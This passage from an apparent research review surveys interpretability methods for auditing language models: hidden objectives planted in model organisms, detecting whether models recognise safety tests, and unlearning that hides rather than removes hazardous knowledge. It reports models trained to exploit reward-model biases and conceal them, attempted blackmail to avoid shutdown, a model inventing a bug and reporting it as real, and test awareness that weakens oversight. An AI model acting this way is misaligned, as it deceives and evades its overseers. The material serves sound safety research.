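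Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that some of the reported failures came from a badly placed threshold, as with the model that answered yes to every logic question. On a test for whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle that tended to say "No" had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. With better training data and other changes, they raised the average score on their own set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. On the hidden word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they asked the same question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, the kept answers were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases met that standard. This check would not catch a mistake that the oracle makes consistently.

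### A hidden objective and the documents behind it

Trainers can also plant a secret goal in a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired it. The model first read documents about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found that all reward models share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others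 were harmful, such as a bias against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor must do more than notice a symptom, such as chocolate in strange places, and must discover that the model knows these are errors in reward models and is exploiting them.

The usefulness of sparse autoencoders for such a discovery seems to depend on their training data. Later in 2025, another team at Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, repeated the exercise with AI agents in place of people. They report that the agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. They suggest that the autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for its own training data.

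Their own experiments support this. They trained an autoencoder on general text and gave it to a newer agent. The autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agent in any version of the test. Agents that could search the early training data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. They did better than agents that could search all the training data, which spent their time on the later stages because they expected the problem to be there. Only natural language autoencoders helped agents find the objective without access to the training data.

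Searching the training data is a good way for a developer to audit its own model. But it worked so well here because the secret was written in documents that anyone could find with the right keyword. If a model developed a similar objective by trial and error during training, there might be no document describing it. An autoencoder trained on the same data might then have no feature for it either.

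### Auditing 56 models

Comparing methods requires more than one model and one secret, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, deferring to users who are wrong, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in some models with documents describing it and in others with conversations demonstrating it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder training had the model imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stricter training also penalised it for confessing.

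An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, of which one had to be right. With nothing but ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confessing | Average effect of white-box tools on success (percentage points) |
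|---|---|---|
| Documents | milder | +6.7 |
| Conversations | milder | less than 1 either way |
| Documents | stricter | −3.5 |
| Conversations | stricter | −3.8 |

White-box tools helped more on some models than the averages suggest. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools. In other cases, the agent failed to use the internal evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only handled the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A white-box method can therefore do well when researchers score its output but still not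 help an investigator who has to form the hypothesis. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

### From planted secrets to natural ones

Planted secrets may be much easier to read from activations than secrets that arise in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 model organisms, including some that hid a word and some that had learned false facts. They ran each model and its original on random web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

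δ = average of (h after training − h before training)

The text had nothing to do with the planted knowledge, yet translating δ into words for a model trained on false facts about baking produced "Culinary". Adding δ to the model's activations while it wrote made its output resemble its training data. An agent given these results and five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the model organisms. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to activations did so for 39%.

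The planted training apparently made these models more likely to predict its subject in any text. When Minder and colleagues removed the part of the activations along δ, the models got worse at predicting the planted documents, and two of the three models tested this way got better at predicting ordinary text. The ordinary training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no such traces. When the researchers mixed in as much unrelated text as planted text, the traces mostly disappeared, and no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the training. Some models also learned the false facts less well under these conditions, so it can be hard to plant a secret firmly without making it easy to detect.

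Trainers also usually plant the secret in the last stage of training. A secret learned at an early stage would be followed by much more training, and a developer might have no earlier version of the model without the secret for comparison. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues tested had also learned to read activations from the original model, which didn't have the secret. An oracle built from a model that already had the secret might treat it as normal.

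In other respects, a natural secret could be easier to find. Most of these model organisms were specially trained not to reveal what they knew, whereas a model that had merely picked up an odd belief might state it when asked. A white-box method's success on planted secrets is therefore weak evidence that it would find natural ones. Failure is more informative, at least when the model was using the secret and had no unusual training to hide it.

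False alarms are another difficulty. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, the models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3% because it wasted time on these confessions. The researchers could tell that the confessions were false because they had trained the models and tested their behaviour. If a model with no planted secret made the same confession, an auditor would need other evidence for it.

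## Whether a model knows it is being tested

Researchers who plant a secret word or a hidden objective in a model can check what interpretability tools find against what they planted. Nobody has a similar record of what a model believes about its situation. A model that reads an email about its own shutdown may treat the email as real, suspect a test, or never consider the question. Researchers can ask the model, but it might hide a suspicion, or form one only because they asked.

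In a safety test, developers stage a situation in which a model could do harm, and take good behaviour there as evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. That evidence is much weaker if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before their release. In 96% of runs of one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Institute's findings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report those findings in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* and conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected. In separate sabotage tests, AISI found that every model it tried could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use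 when prompted to do so.

Neither result shows that a model believed it was in a test. A model can consider the possibility and dismiss it, and one that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one otherwise. Even a model that is sure it is in a test might behave as it would anywhere else. Researchers have turned to activations to find out how a model interprets a situation while it is acting.

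### Turning an activation into a description

A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The describing model receives a single activation h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, rescaled to have length 1. The activation takes the place of one token in a prompt that asks for a description of it, and the model replies with four or five snippets of text, under 500 tokens in total. The rebuilding model sees only this text and has to produce a vector ĥ as close to h as possible. Training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss,

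L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A rebuilding model that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Take two activations, (1, 0) from a text about dogs and (0, 1) from one about baking. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the rebuilding model returns (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), each squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

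A copy of a model that has not been trained on activations produces nonsense when given one in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off many texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model reading each text would need to be "thinking about" at that point. Claude sees only the text, so its descriptions are guesses. The describing model learns to produce these guesses from the corresponding activations, and the rebuilding model learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

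Reinforcement learning then trains the describing model. The model writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each description gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. If one description of the activation for the text about dogs leads to the rebuilt vector (0.96, 0.28) and another leads to (0.8, 0.6), the errors are 0.08 and 0.4, and training makes the first description more likely. Meanwhile, the rebuilding model learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions. A penalty discourages the describing model from drifting away from readable text. By the end of training, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

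Unlike an activation oracle, the autoencoder doesn't need examples with known answers or someone to think of the right question first. But the loss does not reward descriptions for being true or even coherent. In early runs without the warm start, some describing models gradually began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

### Signs of suspicion in tests and in ordinary use

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model is given information that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no hint that the scenario might be a test. But the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

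To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if another model judged that at least one of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers checked 186 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 97% of them.

By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether it takes destructive actions while programming, although it never voiced suspicion there. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The method flagged two of 50 programming sessions from inside the company, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.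 The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, and false alarms were independent, the rule would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

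The method can also miss suspicion that the model states outright. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed suspicion. This is partly because 50 tokens cover little of a response thousands of tokens long. But even at tokens right next to a written statement of suspicion, the descriptions did not mention it. This is worrying because a model's own statement is the nearest thing to an independent record of suspicion. If the descriptions can miss a suspicion that the model is writing down, then a lack of suspicion in the descriptions elsewhere is weak evidence that the model has none.

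### Making the model more or less suspicious

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no right answer to compare the readings with, so they changed conditions that ought to affect suspicion and checked that the readings changed in the expected direction. In one check, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry question from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four possibilities it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

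Such a rewrite changes both the wording and whatever the model concludes from it, so a describing model that only recognised the format of an exam question would also pass this check. The researchers tried to exclude mentions of format from their count, but this proved difficult. They counted excerpts such as "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as showing awareness. Someone can recognise a driving test question while practising at home, and these excerpts show at most that the model recognised the question.

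In the other check, the researchers steered the model. They took its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested, subtracted its activations on a neutral prompt, and added or subtracted the difference while the model worked. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it, even where the model never said it suspected a test. They also reanalysed nine tests from an earlier audit. Six had shown almost no awareness to begin with, and in the other three it fell steadily as they subtracted more.

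But steering changes the activations that the autoencoder reads. If researchers add a vector for "this is a test" and the autoencoder describes the activations as being about a test, they have learned that the autoencoder can detect such a vector. That is useful, but they still don't know whether the vector was present for the same reason in the unsteered model, or whether the model had drawn any conclusion from it.

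The readings also need to be compared with what a second model would guess from the transcript alone. Any capable reader would probably notice that the story about Kyle is contrived, and the warm start trained the describing model to write what a capable reader would say about a text. This resembles the human simulator problem, in which a reporter learns to give people's opinion of a situation instead of what the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the describing model has less room to draw its own conclusions than a model that has read the whole transcript, because it gets only one activation, but they concede that it could still do so in principle. They also used mostly web-like text for the warm start. This probably reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since people write about staged scenarios on the web too.

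### What happens where the descriptions can be checked

Researchers can check many statements in the descriptions against the text the model was reading. For Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about the general theme were right, compared with 28% of those that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of those about details such as quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the autoencoder correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual statements were true.

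No one can calculate the same percentages for statements about what the model suspects. "This is a safety evaluation" might count as a theme, which would make it one of the more reliable kinds of statement. But the rates for themes come from ordinary texts in which the theme is present, and a model may suspect something that isn't in the text.

A better test is whether the descriptions lead researchers to something they can check outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in one prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They guessed that the prompts in some training examples had been translated into English but the answers had not, and then found such examples in the training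 data. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflected a real tendency of the model.

The researchers can also steer the model by editing a description. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but hidden instructions indicated that it would earn a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. Since the edit mentioned no numbers, they take this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed about the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it with the publicly available version of the model.

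The version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective provides a test with a known answer. Anthropic reports that AI agents with access to an autoencoder found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents that had only other interpretability tools. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the invented Oxford study, although the study appeared nowhere in the autoencoder's own training texts. But the model that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the study in its weights and may have supplied some of this knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activation. This difference hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to learn the hidden objective, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know what the model was representing at a particular token.

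The layer an autoencoder was trained on also affected its output. Output from autoencoders trained just before the middle of the network mentioned bias in reward models, while output from those trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

In August 2026, other researchers tested how much the reconstruction depends on the description being true. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the code Anthropic had released. For one autoencoder, they told Claude to write false statements about each text in the warm start. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The rest of the training was the same as for an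 ordinary autoencoder. Another model then judged what share of the statements in the descriptions were "plausible", the researchers' term for true of the text.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

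More than 99% of the statements from the autoencoder that started from falsehoods were implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one. Reinforcement learning made its descriptions only slightly more accurate and made the ordinary autoencoder's descriptions less accurate.

A short argument shows why the loss can't separate true descriptions from false ones. Write D for the describing model and R for the rebuilding model, so that ĥ = R(D(h)). Let f be any reversible rule for altering a description, such as exchanging "dogs" and "baking" wherever they occur. If the describing model applies f to everything it writes, and the rebuilding model first undoes f, then

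R(f⁻¹(f(D(h)))) = R(D(h)).

The rebuilt activations and the loss are unchanged, but the autoencoder now describes texts about greyhounds as texts about baking. The argument resembles the proof that contrast-consistent search can end up detecting any yes-or-no property. Both training objectives reward consistency, and many consistent answers are false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. None of this harmed the reconstruction much, so the rebuilding model was not relying on the exact wording. But if the descriptions consistently swapped dogs and baking, the swap would survive translation. The warm start makes such a swap unlikely in practice, but it also pulls the descriptions towards what Claude would guess, whether or not that guess is right about the model.

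The result on Qwen may have a more ordinary explanation. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and researchers had found earlier that removing the snippet about the last token ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other snippets hardly affected it. An autoencoder trained only on that last snippet still reached an FVE of 0.67. If larger models are similar, the reconstruction would barely depend on most statements about what kind of situation the model is in, including whether it is a test.

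The experiment was limited to one small, rather old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own run on the same model. Even its ordinary autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the two may not fail in the same way. The judge compared statements with the text, but a false statement about the text could in principle be a true description of how the model misread it. Also, nobody building an autoencoder for real use would deliberately start it from falsehoods. Reinforcement learning did remove some kinds of false content. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start, the sentence disappeared within 100 of about 780 steps, because a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping to distinguish activations.

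So the result shows that a high FVE is no evidence that ordinary descriptions are true, though it does not show that they are mostly false. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had an FVE of about 0.61, lower than those of the Qwen autoencoders, and its statements were much more accurate.

### Removing the suspicion

The Jacobian lens is a second way to look for suspicion, and it doesn't need a model to write descriptions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the blackmail test. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" while the model was reading about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it reached the news of its shutdown. But the lens had already shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

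Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether this affected what the model did. They chose 28 tokens that signal an artificial situation, such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark", and ablated the corresponding directions at every token in the middle layers. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without the ablation and in 13 of 180 with it.

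This is the best evidence in this case that an internal sign of suspicion influences behaviour, because it links the lens reading to both what the model says and what it does. It also gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, since in the other 167 runs the model still didn't attempt blackmail, and often reasoned that blackmail would be wrong whatever its own situation. But the ablation may have removed more than suspicion. The list also included "sham" and a fragment of "false", which a model might use when it judges whether something is dishonest, and weakening that judgement could also make blackmail more likely.

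A word in the lens also doesn't identify a specific proposition. In other transcripts that Gurnee and colleagues examined, "fake" appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that someone had fabricated to manipulate it. It appeared again when Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one and report it as real. The same word accompanied a suspicion about a test, a suspicion about a document and the model's own plan to deceive. A researcher has to use the context to tell which of these it reflects, as a second model reading the transcript would.

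Gurnee and colleagues interpret the lens through global workspace theory. According to this theory, the human brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of these processes. They argue that the concepts the lens picks out play a similar role in Claude. The model can report them, bring them up on request and use them in many different tasks. When Claude was told to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly and the lens showed "orange".

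The workspace appears to be small, with under 10% of the network's activity and room for only a few dozen concepts at once, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). With its contents removed, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero. Gurnee and colleagues also identified attention heads that seem to pass these concepts from one token to another. When they disabled the top 1% of these heads, the model reported a planted thought 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling random heads did not reduce the rate.

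If this account is right, the lens is well suited to finding a suspicion that the model is reasoning about, but would be much worse at finding a habit. A model that had seen thousands of staged tests in training might learn to behave more carefully whenever a prompt looked like one, without using its workspace, just as it continues a Spanish passage in Spanish even when its workspace holds "French". Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour could bypass the workspace.

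Experts disagree about the comparison with the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the human workspace, whose theory they helped develop. The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that Anthropic's study keeps few of the theory's requirements beyond those that follow from being able to report something. He also points out, in *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, that the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure. Anthropic does not claim to have shown that Claude has experiences. The blackmail result depends on the ablation, so it would stand even if "workspace" were a bad name for what the lens reads.

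### From experiments to monitoring

Anthropic already uses readings of this kind to assess new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the company's behavioural audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

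Monitoring a model in use is harder, partly because of the computation required. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes, so applying it to every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic still bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. But Jack Lindsey wrote in December 2026, when announcing new priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team, that these tools are too unreliable to serve as the main safeguard.

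Cheema objects that the audit scores don't measure what matters most for a safety test, which is how much the model's behaviour would change, and in which direction, if it didn't suspect it was being tested. A score of 6 means a judge thought the suspicion affected a choice, but it doesn't show what the model would otherwise have chosen. The ablation on Sonnet 4.5 did compare behaviour with and without the suspicion, but only for blackmail and in an older model.

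## Knowledge that was meant to be removed

The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations could miss a suspicion even while the model was writing it down. Such misses matter even more when a developer wants to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, because the developer hopes the search will find nothing. Researchers have tried to remove such knowledge by *unlearning*, which means further training a finished model to forget chosen material and keep the rest. Developers could instead train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, can get around refusals.

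### How unlearning works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of unlearning. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and its questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous topics but harmless in itself. The test includes 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Unlearning counts as successful if a model's score falls close to that level while its scores on general tests stay about the same.

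The same paper introduced a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU uses a "forget" set of texts on the unwanted topic and a "retain" set of ordinary texts, and adjusts weights in a few MLP layers to minimise

L = average of ‖h′ − cu‖² over forget texts + α × average of ‖h′ − h‖² over retain texts.

Here h is an activation in the original model and h′ is the same activation in the model being trained. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, c sets its strength, and α sets how much the retain texts count. Suppose cu is (0, 6). If a text on the unwanted topic has the activation (2, 1), its squared distance from cu is 4 + 25 = 29, and training pushes the activation towards (0, 6). An ordinary text with the activation (3, 1) adds nothing to the loss as long as its activation doesn't change. After training, later layers receive much the same meaningless vector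 for any text on the unwanted topic.

This formula does not require the weights that store the facts to change. The model can satisfy it by learning to recognise the topic and scrambling its activations when it does.

Other methods target the model's output. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the forget texts less likely. Gradient difference does the same but adds ordinary training on the retain texts. A third approach trains the model on wrong answers.

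*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study, which found that a model can appear to have forgotten something in standard tests but still reveal it when given altered questions and strategic prompts. The researchers recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). If such prompts fail, others might still succeed, and nobody can try them all.

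### Retraining on some of the facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish removing a fact from making it harder to access, and define removal exactly. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

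I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 and all the training texts had said so, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

By this definition, a model can fail by being wrong too reliably. If unlearning makes it always choose the wrong answer to a two-option question, anyone who knows this can pick the other option, so the weights still carry the full bit of information. A WMDP score well below 25%, the score expected from guessing, would be suspicious for the same reason.

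Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test to estimate it. They collected facts, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, chosen so that knowing one should not help anyone guess another. They used unlearning to try to remove all of these facts from Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. If the model could answer those again too, it could not have learned them from the retraining, because knowing when a treaty was signed does not reveal when an unrelated war began. The information must have been in the weights already, and the retraining only undid whatever had kept the model from using it.

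They measured

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For three sets of facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was above 88% with each of RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. These figures include only versions of the model that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to keep. The rate somewhat overstates recovery because it does not subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is still 80% of the original's lead over chance.

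The argument depends on the facts being independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and applied the same retraining to a model that had never seen these people. Its accuracy on the remaining birth years was at most 31.2%, not far above chance. They could not be as sure that real facts were independent, though they removed overlapping questions from WMDP.

They also built a model in which they knew the information was hidden. They taught it the invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the stored facts could not have changed. Accuracy on the birth years to be forgotten fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden knowledge in at least one model known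 to contain it.

Retraining still recovered the forgotten years when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%. This suggests that the need to protect other knowledge was not the only reason the methods failed.

Recently learned facts were harder to recover after unlearning. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birth years in the ordinary way and then used gradient difference or wrong answers to unlearn them, the recovery rate was under 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, this is hardly better than the model that had never seen the people. They suspect that facts added late in training are stored superficially and easier to remove. An unlearning method that works on planted facts may therefore fail on facts from the main training.

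Deeb and Roger note that probes have low accuracy on models treated with RMU even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge, so someone relying on probes alone would have wrongly concluded that it was gone. We would expect low probe accuracy from RMU's formula, which scrambles the activations that a probe reads.

The paper's own retraining test can also miss knowledge that remains in the model. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, since practice on some problems helps with others.

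### What unlearning changed inside 23 models

Retraining can show that knowledge survived unlearning, but not how the model came to withhold it. To study how, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron before and after unlearning in publicly released models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material in WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

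The detailed figures here come from 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. On questions the models had answered correctly before unlearning, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first most of the time. Their multiple-choice scores had understated how much knowledge they retained.

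A model might rank some right answers first without knowing anything about security, for instance because the wrong options sound odd. The interventions are better evidence that knowledge remains. In several models with about 460,000 neurons each, resetting a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning returned some suppressed answers to first place. Those few dozen neurons are unlikely to have contained the answers themselves. In the companion paper on how facts are stored, deleting each of 15 of the 18 test facts required changing between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 新智元.

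Another intervention further weakens this objection. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in one general direction. Shone and Dunlap removed only this shift in models treated with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. The right answer then ranked first on 72–84% of questions, compared with 32–47% before. A single direction shared by all the questions can hardly specify which of four answers is right on each one, so that information must have come from weights that unlearning had left in place.

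They found two main ways in which knowledge stayed hidden in the models. Some models had learned something like a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. The trigger was text about cybersecurity, which disrupted the computation that followed. These models looked the most successful on the ordinary test. RMU encourages exactly this kind of switch because its formula rewards scrambled activations on one topic and unchanged ones everywhere else.

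Gradient ascent and three other unlearning methods (NPO, SimNPO and TAR) produced models that seemed to work out the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the output. All four methods amplified a set of neurons that are active on all text. TAR made these neurons hundreds of times as active as before, and the other methods made them 3 to 50 times as active.

The other nine models no longer ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they used to get right. They might have lost the knowledge, or their hiding mechanism might affect probabilities as well as letters, as the trigger could.

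### Erasing concepts directly

If training a model to act ignorant mostly hides its knowledge, finding and deleting that knowledge might work better. Sparse autoencoders offer one way to target a topic. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU because nobody can interpret the changes it makes, and proposes instead setting selected features for the unwanted topic to a fixed value whenever they become active. This makes the intervention's target clear but leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the model can leave the intervention out. *K-Bench* (2026) similarly argues that methods that act only while a model is running preserve its general abilities but may leave the underlying representation intact.

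Other methods delete features from the weights. PISCES, which Barez and colleagues include in their survey, breaks down the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream into features and subtracts those related to the unwanted concept. If a neuron adds 3 times a chess feature plus 2 times a France feature, erasing chess leaves 2 times France, whereas switching the neuron off would remove both. But PISCES can erase only what its features capture, and a dictionary of features is incomplete. The vectors that represent the input tokens, which are outside the MLP layers, can also carry information about a concept.

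A model's output might not show that a fact has been erased. When Shone and Dunlap disabled neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. A model that has lost a fact may still give a confident answer that fits its remaining associations, so we can't rely on refusals or nonsense to tell us that knowledge has gone.

In very small networks, researchers can check the weights directly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) trains a two-layer network on a logical formula and treats each clause in the formula as a concept. Some neurons encode clauses through visibly positive weights, while others suppress false matches. A researcher can therefore see whether unlearning deleted the weights for a clause or left them in place and suppressed their effect. No one understands a language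 model's encoding well enough to do this.

Developers can also plan for removal before training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method from December 2025 that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of the weights, which developers can delete after training. A project from July 2026 puts such knowledge into modules that developers can switch on and off. How well either method works depends on how much of the knowledge it keeps out of the rest of the network.

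### Models that never read the material

Leaving knowledge out of the training data should be the safest way to keep it out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about biological threats. The stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training. A second version, used for the last part of training, passed such documents to a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers observed no harm to unrelated abilities.

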